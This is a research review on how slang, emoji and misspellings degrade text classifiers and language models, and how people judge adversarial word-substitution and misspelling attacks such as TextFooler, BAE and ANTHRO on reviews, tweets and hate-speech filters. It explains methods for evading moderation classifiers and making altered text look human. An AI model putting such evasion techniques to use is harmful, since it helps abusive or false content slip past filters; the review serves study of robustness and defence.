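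### Slang, emoji and filler words in an inference test

*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) tested both kinds of failure on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is running in the park" implies "A person is outdoors" and contradicts "The man is asleep". It neither implies nor contradicts "The man is training for a race", so that pair is neutral. The task has little to do with moderation, but a single word often determines the answer, which makes it easy to see when a model has misread a word.

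The study compares two language models. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters and a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 units. RoBERTa-large has 355 million, and its tokeniser can spell out any character in smaller pieces, so it never needs the "unknown" marker. Aluguvelly trained both on unaltered text from two collections: SNLI, which pairs image captions with sentences by paid workers, and MultiNLI, which covers ten genres, including fiction and telephone conversations. A program then rewrote about 9,800 test pairs from each collection in several ways:

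- It replaced standard phrases with slang, such as "going to" with "gonna" and "friend" with "homie".
- It replaced common nouns and verbs with emoji, on average 3.2 words per pair in SNLI.
- It added one of nine filler expressions, such as "no cap" (no lie) or "deadass" (seriously), to the end of the second sentence.
- It made all three changes at once.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered text and the change in percentage points after each rewrite. It includes GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, which received only a one-line instruction and no training on the task.

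| Model and test set | Unaltered | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.1% | −1.1 | −8.1 | −8.9 | −13.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.1% | −0.3 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 87.9% | −0.6 | −4.9 | −1.6 | −6.3 |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.5% | −0.7 | −0.5 | −6.0 | −5.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.6% | −0.5 | −0.8 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
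| GPT-4o-mini, MultiNLI | 82.6% | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Slang had little effect. Both tokenisers handled it without difficulty, and forms like "gonna" and "pic" are so common online that they probably appeared often in the models' training data. The paper's examples are mostly shortened or respelled words. None is an ordinary word used in a new sense, like "mid", so the test may have missed the more difficult kind of slang.

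Emoji lowered both models' scores on SNLI by about eight points, although RoBERTa is 25 times larger. ELECTRA's tokeniser replaced at least one emoji with the "unknown" marker in 93.6% of the pairs, with an average of 2.9 markers per pair. RoBERTa's tokeniser kept every emoji but broke it up, which raised the average number of units per word by 16.7%, from 1.15 to 1.35. Filler words raised it by only 1.8% and produced no "unknown" markers in ELECTRA. They still lowered ELECTRA's score by 8.9 points, presumably because its training on inference hadn't taught it to ignore them. RoBERTa's score fell less, perhaps because its earlier training included more informal writing.

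The two failures also led to different mistakes. With a filler word added, ELECTRA labelled 14% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions, compared with 4% when the program used emoji. For example, it labelled "boys play football deadass" as contradicting a caption about two young boys playing football. ELECTRA's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.2%, so the filler word overturned at least one in ten of its correct answers. An attack paper would report that as a success rate of at least 10%, for an edit that needs no queries and no knowledge of the model.

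Replacing words with emoji lowered every model's score on MultiNLI by less than a point. Aluguvelly suggests that GPT-4o-mini was trained on more varied text, but that doesn't explain why ELECTRA's score also fell so little. The emoji list covers things and actions that appear in image captions, such as men, dogs and running, so the program probably replaced far fewer words in MultiNLI's government documents and fiction.

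All of this informality is synthetic. The program changed every word it could, and Aluguvelly expects smaller losses on real posts. People also tend to put an emoji after a sentence to show how they feel, and seldom replace each noun with one.

### Which remedy worked for which failure

Aluguvelly tried two remedies. One is a program that turns each emoji into a word, expands slang and deletes fillers before the tokeniser runs. The other is extra training that includes informal copies of about half the model's training examples. The table shows accuracy on SNLI.

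| Remedy | ELECTRA, emoji | ELECTRA, filler | RoBERTa, emoji | RoBERTa, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| Conversion to standard English | 88.7% | 82.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Extra training | 84.7% | 89.4% | 92.7% | 92.9% |
| Both | 89.0% | 89.3% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

For ELECTRA, converting emoji back to words worked much better than extra training, because no training can recover a word that the tokeniser has discarded. Conversion restored the exact original word only 73% of the time, since the same emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", but accuracy still returned to within half a point of the original. The emoji had therefore kept nearly all the meaning the task required, and the errors occurred because the model could not process them.

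Aluguvelly writes that conversion beat extra training on emoji for both models, but the figures for RoBERTa on SNLI are nearly equal. A tie fits the proposed explanation better than a win for conversion would, because RoBERTa receives every emoji in pieces and can learn what the pieces mean. Its trouble with emoji looks more like unfamiliarity than lost input.

Extra training removed almost all the harm from filler words, but the training copies used the same nine expressions as the test. The result shows that a model can learn to ignore nine known expressions, and new slang will include others. Something seems to have gone wrong in the test of conversion on fillers, where ELECTRA scored only 82.4%. The paper reports that the program finds every filler, and removing the filler restores the original sentence, on which ELECTRA scored 89.1%.

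With both remedies, ELECTRA scored 88.9% on the pairs with all three changes, up from 75.9% and ahead of GPT-4o-mini's 81.6%. The two models scored about the same on MultiNLI. A small classifier can catch up with a general model on informal text if its developers know what kind of informality to expect.

### Misspelled hate speech

Slang also barely lowered accuracy on real tweets, but misspellings lowered it more. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, Abusager and Saguer (2026) trained classifiers to sort 39,747 hateful tweets into five kinds, such as attacks on people's religion or age. They then used a program to alter 3,000 tweets, 97.5% of which their standard RoBERTa classifier had labeled correctly before the changes.

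| Change to the tweet | Mild | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters (5%, 10%, 15%) | 92.5% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Replaced letters (5%, 10%, 15%) | 92.2% | 86.3% | 79.3% |
| Inserted letters (5%, 10%, 15%) | 93.4% | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| Deleted words (10%, 20%, 30%) | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Abbreviations (10%, 20%, 30%) | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Slang (10%, 20%, 30%) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

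The slang result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The model scored the same at all three levels of slang and got one more tweet right than it did with no slang, so the program may have found hardly any words to replace. The researchers had also turned emoji into words and expanded contractions beforehand.

The misspellings are far denser than in ordinary writing. Tweets in this collection average about 147 characters, so even the mild setting alters around seven letters per tweet. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that about 2% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. Human editors had standardised 6.9% of the words in a set of English tweets that the paper also uses. At those rates, a 30-word tweet would contain one or two irregular spellings.

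### Whether artificial typos can stand in for real ones

Researchers generate misspellings with a program so that they can control how many there are and know the correct version of every word. They have disagreed about whether the results apply to human errors ever since Belinkov and Bisk (2017) compared the two kinds of error in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays, then put them into French, German and Czech transcripts of talks wherever a word had a recorded misspelling, which was 40% to 51% of the words.

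One translation system, which builds up each word from its letters, scored 42.5 on clean French-to-English text and 17.4 on text with real errors. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). Training the system on swapped letters, scrambled words or keyboard slips made it good at handling those same changes, but it still scored only 16.4 to 18.7 on real errors. Training on real errors raised that score to 36.0.

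To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors. Around a third were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters. Their programs produced neither kind directly.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) replied in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that a better mixture does help. During training, they left 60% of the words alone and deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped a letter in the rest, using each change equally often. On German with as many real errors as possible, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. The recovery was a little over a quarter for French and about a fifth for Czech. Deletion mattered most. Without it, the German score dropped back to 15.0. This fits the many missing letters in Belinkov and Bisk's sample.

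The earlier finding therefore holds for the noise that Belinkov and Bisk used, but not for artificial noise in general. But the gains were large only when errors were very frequent. When real errors affected between 1.6% and 3.3% of words, which is closer to the rate on Reddit, the gain was 1.2 points for French, 0.2 for German and zero for Czech.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tried their method on Reddit posts, and it made no clear difference. Translation got half a point worse from English to French and half a point better from French to English. They point out that misspellings are a small part of what sets these posts apart. The posts also contain new words and names, borrowings from English, emoticons and shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which a program that changes one letter can't produce. *Robust Machine Translation with Domain Sensitive Pseudo-Sources* (2019) makes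 the same objection to Belinkov and Bisk's noise, and instead trains a model to write sentences in the style of social media. A classifier's resistance to artificial typos is therefore weak evidence about how it handles tweets, even if the typos are realistic.

Peters and Martins later found that newer translation models handle both much better. They estimated how much translation quality would fall if every word had two letters swapped. From English to French, a small model trained for that language pair would lose 71 points on a quality scale where it scored 88 on clean text, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would lose about four. To test real informal writing, they translated tweets alongside versions that people had cleaned up by hand. From English to German, the slang and misspellings lowered estimated quality by 6.5 points for the small models and 1.2 points for GPT-3.5. Size alone does not explain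 the improvement, since one model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the small ones.

### Large language models and typing errors

A survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), found only a few tests of large language models on misspelled text, and each test showed some loss of accuracy. More recent tests suggest that the loss depends a good deal on the task.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, put real typos from Wikipedia edits into about 14% of the words in their English tests. On inference, the smallest of nine models lost 10.6 points and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, lost 5.3. Every model lost less than one point on average when the task was to recognize what a user wanted from a voice assistant, such as to play an album. Those requests are short and come in only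 seven types, so a model can often identify the type of request from one or two intact words.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared random typos, typos that imitate keyboard slips, and real typos from Wikipedia on one model, a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. With four typos for every ten words, the model solved 26% of mathematics problems with random typos, 36% with real ones and 43% with keyboard-like ones, so random typos exaggerated the harm. On inference, the kind of typo made almost no difference, and all scores were between 49% and 50%. The comparison with real typing errors is not exact, because some edits in the Wikipedia set replace a word with a different one.

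*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) simulated keyboard slips for five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Among the models tested at different typo rates, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error. With an error in every word, those models lost 30 to 40 points on school mathematics problems. Several errors in one word did more damage than the same number spread over several words, because a reader can still work out a word with one wrong letter from its context.

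Hu and colleagues trace most of the harm to the tokeniser. Across all the changes they tested, including transcripts of speech, accuracy fell most when few of the question's original tokens remained, while adding extra tokens did little damage. One model, Qwen3-8B, could also reason at length before answering. Random wrong letters lowered its accuracy by 7.3 points with reasoning switched off, but caused no measurable drop with reasoning on. That result comes from only 164 problems, but it suggests that reasoning before answering can help a model recover from many typos.

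Some of the reported losses may also come from the scoring method. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that errors in a prompt often made the model worse at following instructions about its output without making the translation itself worse. An automatic scorer could then miss a translation that a person would easily find.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models keep more of their accuracy when there are many typos. The open models in all these tests are much smaller than the best current models, which probably lose less accuracy. No published test seems to use typing errors from people's own messages to a chatbot.

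A model that tolerates accidental typos may still be vulnerable to attack. Accidental typos can fall on any word, while an attack such as Jin and colleagues' TextFooler looks for the words on which the answer depends. TextFooler did far less damage when it changed words at random. A language model that can handle one typo in ten words could still fail if that typo is in the only insult.

### How an attack's own tools cope with slang

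Informal writing can also make the attacker's software fail. None of the attack studies described so far measured how often TextFooler's synonym table, part-of-speech tagger or similarity check fails on slang. The results from Przybyła, Herel and their colleagues are only indirect evidence of such failures.

Failures in different tools would distort the results in opposite directions. When the synonym table has no entry for a slang word, posts look harder to attack than they are. But suppose the recipe replaces "mid" with "middle" in the tweet about the finale, and the new sentence passes the similarity check. If the classifier's label changes, the attack counts as a success even though the tweet no longer means that the finale was bad.

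Evidence from question answering suggests that similarity programs may be sensitive to style. *Out of Style* (2025) tested systems that search for relevant documents before they answer. The search program turns questions and documents into vectors and compares them, much as TextFooler's check does with sentences. Rewriting the questions to change their formality lowered scores for correct answers by between 8% and 33%, depending on the question set and the language model. On one set, the score fell by 16% with a 72-billion-parameter model and by 19% with a related 3-billion-parameter model. Since the drop was only slightly smaller with the far larger model, much of it probably arose in the search, although the experiment does not test the search program separately.

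## What human readers make of the altered text

Similarity programs cannot reliably detect whether an attack has changed a text's meaning, so some researchers have asked people instead. Attackers often need an altered text to convince readers as well as get past a filter. Someone spreading a false rumour, for example, needs readers to understand the same rumour and believe that a person wrote it. If readers get a different message or suspect tampering, the attack still counts as a success on a benchmark but is of little use to the attacker.

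### Four limits on an alteration

Attack papers differ in which changes to a text they allow. To make them comparable, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds of limit that an attacker may have to respect. It illustrates each limit with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks that limit.

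| Limit | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Edit distance | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last version means the same as the original, but a reader may suspect someone has changed it, because the first recorded use of "gonna" is from 1806.

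Whether altered text looks suspicious, and whether that matters, depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence could pass unnoticed in a small child's homework but look odd in an academic paper. People who download a pirated PDF may know that someone has altered it and not care. Someone who posts "!d10t" doesn't need to hide the change from readers, but a phishing email has to look genuine.

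### Stricter checks and far fewer successes

Morris and colleagues tested two methods that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines and selects partly altered texts. For each method and review collection, they took 100 successful attacks. Ten online workers compared each altered text with its original and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' pass mark of 4 ("agree"). In one successful TextFooler attack, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

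The researchers then used people's ratings to find out how strict TextFooler's checks would have to be. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5, in the version they tested, to 0.9, and required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results of attacking BERT.

| Collection | Meaning rating, usual checks | Meaning rating, strict checks | Success, usual checks | Success, strict checks |
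|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, but with the other strict checks, the attack succeeded on 87% of the IMDB reviews and 53% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Removing only the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points.

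These low rates understate how often TextFooler can succeed without changing the meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that a threshold at which people agree on average also excludes many good replacements with lower similarity scores. When Herel and colleagues left the thresholds unchanged and had people judge the finished attacks, the rate for Rotten Tomatoes was 42%, although they used a different classifier.

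Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in the version of TextFooler they used. The program compared each altered text with the previous alteration, not with the original, so the text could drift from the original in small steps. Closing the loophole, with the thresholds unchanged, reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

### Judging one replaced word at a time

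Hauser and colleagues also reached the harshest verdict on these attacks, concluding that between 96% and 99% of those they analysed did not preserve meaning. They tested four attack methods against BERT (TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and BAE), using news items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE take suggestions from BERT.

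Online workers rated 100 single-word replacements from each recipe, each shown in a short fragment of the surrounding text with the changed word highlighted. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. The researchers called a replacement valid if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree". By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

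Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it was valid. Nobody rated the whole texts. The researchers calculated the share of valid ones instead:

P(valid text) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that replace exactly i words, q is the share of replacements that are valid, and the sum runs over every possible number of replaced words. TextFooler's q is 0.24, so a text has a 24% chance of being valid with one replaced word, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The average over all attacks is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

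The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, because a reader who accepts each change separately may reject all of them together. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts are full of words with safe synonyms, and good replacements may cluster in those texts. At the extreme, if the replacements in any one text were either all good or all bad, roughly 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid.

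### Why the estimates differ so much

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, and got a much milder result. They recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a paid survey site, and showed them reviews of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Some of the reviews had been altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using nine recipes that change whole words. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, seeing them one at a time and never seeing two versions of the same review.

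Participants labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28% error rate that the paper emphasises.

TextFooler appears in all three studies, and its results depend heavily on what the researchers asked.

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | whether a single replacement keeps the meaning of a fragment | about 4% of texts valid, by calculation |
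| Morris and colleagues | whether all the changes together keep the meaning of the text | average rating of 3.28 out of 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | whether the altered text is positive or negative | 85.9% of texts labelled correctly |

A text can keep its label even when its meaning changes a good deal. If "the soup was terrible" becomes "the broth was horrific", the review is still negative, though a strict rater might reject both replacements. In their calculation, Hauser and colleagues also reject a whole text if one word is doubtful.

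Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long texts with only a few differences don't pay attention to the details. Two members of that team, Meng and Wattenhofer, had earlier asked workers to label whole reviews in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020). They found that accuracy on IMDB was only 2% lower for altered reviews than for the originals. Morris and colleagues add that the question has to be precise, because people will call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when they mean different things.

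The right standard for judging an altered text depends on what the attacker wants. An abusive message is still abusive if one insult is swapped for another, so the attacker only needs the correct label to stay the same, but someone spreading a false claim about a particular person or date has to preserve its exact meaning. If an attack counts as valid whenever the correct label still applies, the results from Dyrmishi and colleagues are more relevant than the figure of 96% to 99%, which does not estimate how many attacks are invalid in that sense.

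### Smooth but wrong, or right but clumsy

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. The answers to both questions vary widely across the nine recipes.

| Attack | How it chooses or searches for replacements | Labelled correctly | Suspected of computer alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | | 88.8% | 21.4% |
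| IGA | evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | one word at a time | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | one word at a time | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | one word at a time | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | blank-filling language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | blank-filling language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
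| CLARE | blank-filling language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine | | 71.9% | 60.3% |

People did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when they judged whether a review altered by BAE or CLARE was originally positive or negative. Yet these two recipes aroused less suspicion than most. Both use a model to fill in blanks, and since antonyms often fit the same blank, the result can be a fluent review with the opposite verdict. TextFooler's replacements usually keep the verdict but often sound clumsy. FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack, comes closest to keeping the verdict without arousing suspicion. However, it could change at most 20% of the words, while the study included texts from most other recipes with up to 40% changed. This gave FGA an advantage, because suspicion rose with the number of altered words.

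In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who swapped words in reviews fooled a sentiment classifier 48.8% of the time. Other people then rated the altered reviews for sentiment and naturalness, and the human-made versions were no better than those of the best algorithms on either count. Part of the difficulty in preserving sentiment and naturalness therefore seems to come from replacing single words, not only from the programs that choose the replacements.

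### Letter edits on factual claims

Attacks that change letters keep the words recognisable, which made a large difference in the 2024 competition where judges rejected most of BeamAttack's texts. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for all six teams. The judges examined 100 successful attacks from each team, all on claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The table's last column multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of judged texts that kept their meaning.

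| Team | Main kind of edit | Changed the classifier's answer | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to judges | Rough rate of success with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters and replaced words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters and split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
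| Palöri | replaced words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | replaced words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | replaced or deleted words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

OpenFact won the competition on automatic scores across all tasks, and SINAI came last. The OpenFact team later reviewed some of its own altered texts and found that about 15% fully kept their meaning (*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, 2024).

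Factual claims are an especially hard test for word replacement because changing 1990 to 1991 can make a true statement false, while the same edit would rarely matter in a film review. The judges, half of whom were members of the competing teams, saw only successful attacks and did not say whether the texts looked odd. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers might distrust a message with strangely shaped letters, even if they can read it easily.

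### How suspicious the altered reviews look

Morris and colleagues found readers about as suspicious as the larger study did. Their workers judged that a computer had altered 57% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences changed by TextFooler and 18.6% of the originals. With the stricter checks, the workers' accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 69% to 59%; guessing would give 50%.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. Online workers rated Rotten Tomatoes sentences from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence, without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The original sentences averaged 2.05. Sentences altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.23, those by TextFooler 2.24, those by Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling attack 2.55, and those by BAE 2.68.

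The share of altered texts that count as suspicious depends on the cut-off. Of the ratings given to altered sentences, 27% were 4 or 5, and 71% were 2 or higher. Tonni and colleagues note that the second figure is closer to the 60% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But with that cut-off, 61% of the original sentences also count as suspicious. Under either cut-off, the share is only ten points higher for altered sentences than for originals, compared with 39 points in the earlier study.

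The gap is even smaller for TextFooler alone. Workers gave a 4 or 5 to 21% of its sentences and 17% of the originals, whereas Morris and colleagues found a 38-point gap with the same recipe on the same collection. The scale may have encouraged cautious answers. Workers also disagreed often, and only 43 of the 315 sentences rated by three workers got the same score from all three. BAE was less suspicious than TextFooler in the 2023 study but more suspicious here. It is therefore unsettled how easily people notice a typical attack, even in film reviews.

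Readers in all these experiments knew that some texts might be altered. When Tonni and colleagues told a second group that most of the sentences had been altered, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the attacks ranked in the same order. People scrolling through a website get no such warning and would probably notice less.

An attacker could also aim for naturalness directly. Tonni and colleagues tried eleven automatic similarity measures and found that they had almost no correlation with how suspicious people rated the text, so they trained a program to predict those ratings and added it to TextFooler as a further check. A small test used 23 sentences that the program had rated as suspicious. For 18 of them, most workers found the new version more human.

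### From reviews to tweets

In TCAB and in the study by Herel and colleagues, human raters judged whether altered tweets kept their message, but not whether they looked natural. For the threads in BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues assume that an altered text keeps its label if it is similar enough to the original, and say that setting the threshold for each task would require a study with human raters.

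*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) contains the only direct measurement of naturalness on social media text in these studies, covering 41 Twitter threads. In its attack, a language model rephrases parts of a text, and the changes are applied gradually until the classifier changes its decision. Two linguists compared the output with that of older attacks that replace single words. Among the threads where they had a preference, they favoured the new attack for preserving meaning in 69% of cases, but for naturalness in only 52%. On news articles, the figures were 75% and 59%.

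For the threads, the researchers had asked the model for a more formal style, which had worked best against the classifiers in earlier tests. This may have made its text seem less natural among informal posts. The linguists only chose between two altered versions, so the test did not measure whether either would pass for a real thread. The model also had only seven billion parameters, and a current one could probably imitate a thread's style much better.

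In film reviews, Tonni and colleagues found that misspellings looked more suspicious than TextFooler's synonyms. The usual expectation is that this order would reverse in tweets, because misspellings would look more ordinary there and odd synonyms stranger. None of these studies tested either claim on tweets.

An odd spelling is evidence of tampering only if it is rarer in ordinary writing than in altered writing. If irregular spellings were spread evenly at the 6.9% rate in the tweets that Peters and Martins used, about two-thirds of 15-word tweets would contain at least one. They probably cluster in some people's posts, so the true share is lower, but a single misspelling would still be weak evidence of tampering. This argument applies best to edits that resemble human typing mistakes, such as "fianle" for "finale". People are less likely to type a random letter in the middle of a word,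 as in DeepWordBug's "Texm".

Text that looks ordinary can still be hard to read. In TCAB, DeepWordBug's misspellings preserved the correct label less often on climate tweets than on IMDB reviews, perhaps because a short post gives readers less context for working out a misspelled word.

One result that seems to support the idea that mistakes look human is doubtful, because Dyrmishi and colleagues may have read the answers behind it the wrong way round. They report that participants suspected 45% of the altered reviews in which they saw grammatical errors and 73% of those in which they saw none. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. By the researchers' reading, CLARE's texts had the most errors and BERT-Attack's the fewest when people saw them alone, while the opposite was true when people saw the originals alongside.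 Reversing the answers would remove that conflict, and would also mean that apparent errors made a review more suspicious.

The case for the second half rests on style. In the invented tweet about the series finale, a synonym attack might produce "ngl that culmination was sooo mid". "Culmination" is a fair synonym but too formal for the tweet. However, people mix styles online as a joke, and many readers are used to posts they only half understand. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 87% of the altered reviews they found unclear and 26% of those they found very clear. If readers are as suspicious of unclear posts, they will also suspect genuine tweets full of unfamiliar slang, and an odd synonym will stand out less.

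## How people really alter words online

The misspelling attacks described so far make edits that researchers thought might fool a classifier, such as swapping two letters or putting an accent on every character. Another approach is to collect odd spellings that people have already posted and attack with those. The people who wrote them expected readers to understand, so their spellings should be easier to read than "Texm" and look less suspicious. Researchers can also check the collection to see how many of the invented edits people really use.

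### Spelling habits in real posts

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways people alter words in comments, tweets and search queries. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) sorts similar spellings into types and adds dropped letters to the list.

| Habit | Ordinary word | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating letters | dirty | dirrrty |
| Spelling by sound | republican | republikan |
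| Adding hyphens | depression | de-pres-sion |
| Using symbols or digits for letters | Russian | Russ!an |
| Dropping letters | stupid | stupd |
| Using capitals to add a meaning | democrats | democRATs |

Ye and colleagues suggest that people alter words for three purposes: to get past a filter ("Russ!an"), to catch the eye ("brooooooo") and to repeat a political joke ("repubLIEcan"). Only the first purpose is evasion. The capitals in "democRATs" leave every letter in place but add an insult, so a program that converts the word back to "democrats" removes part of the message.

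### Looking up a word in ANTHRO

Le and colleagues built an attack called ANTHRO from 18.3 million texts in nine collections, most of which other researchers had assembled to study abuse, hate speech or rumours. ANTHRO contains more than 600,000 altered spellings.

ANTHRO relies on the idea that people who respell a word usually keep its sound. It files every word under a code adapted from Soundex, an old system for matching surnames with different spellings. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.

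Le and colleagues changed the method to treat a look-alike character as the letter it resembles, so "0" counts as "o" and "@" as "a". They also changed it to keep the first k + 1 letters of a word, where k is a setting. With k = 1, "dirty" keeps its first two letters, "r" becomes 6, "t" becomes 3, and a zero fills the last place, which gives DI630. A run of the same consonant counts once, so "dirrrty" has the same code.

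Many unrelated words share a code, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance. The candidates for a word w are

G(w) = { v : S(v) = S(w) and Lev(v, w) ≤ d }

where v is any word in the collection, S is the sound code, Lev is the edit distance, and d is the limit. Here is a lookup for "dirty" with k = 1. "Dirrrty" is an example from Le and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

| Word in the collection | Sound code | Edits from "dirty" | Candidate if d = 1? | Candidate if d = 2? |
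|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirrty | DI630 | 1 | yes | yes |
| dirrrty | DI630 | 2 | no | yes |
| dirt | DI630 | 1 | yes | yes |
| durty | DU630 | 1 | no | no |
| ditty | DI300 | 1 | no | no |

The sound code correctly excludes "ditty", but it also excludes "durty", which a person might well write. Setting k = 0 would admit "durty", and also "dart" if d = 2. "Dirt" passes under either limit, although it is a different word. Ye and colleagues noticed the same fault with "maim" and "mam".

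The rest of the attack works like TextBugger but uses these candidates instead of invented edits. The spellings come from people, but the search still requires confidence scores and many queries. Le and colleagues used k = 1 and d = 1 in their experiments, which rules out heavily stretched spellings such as "dirrrty".

### How many invented misspellings people use

Le and colleagues then measured how many of each attack's perturbations appear in real comments. For news sites, they had each attack alter more than 3,000 offensive words in every way it could, and searched 34 million comments for the results. For Reddit, they used only five offensive words and counted a spelling if at least 50 different users had written it.

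| Attack | Met the Reddit test | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% of about 29,000 |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% of about 152,000 |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% of about 19,000 |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% of about 19,000 |

TextBugger did much better on Reddit than on the news sites, probably because the five Reddit words are very common swear words and Reddit has more than five billion comments, enough for somebody to have tried most of the simple misspellings. The news test covers thousands of rarer insults in far fewer comments. Even there, about 11,000 of TextBugger's spellings appeared, compared with 16,000 of ANTHRO's. But for each spelling that people had used, TextBugger also produced about 13 that appeared in none of the comments.

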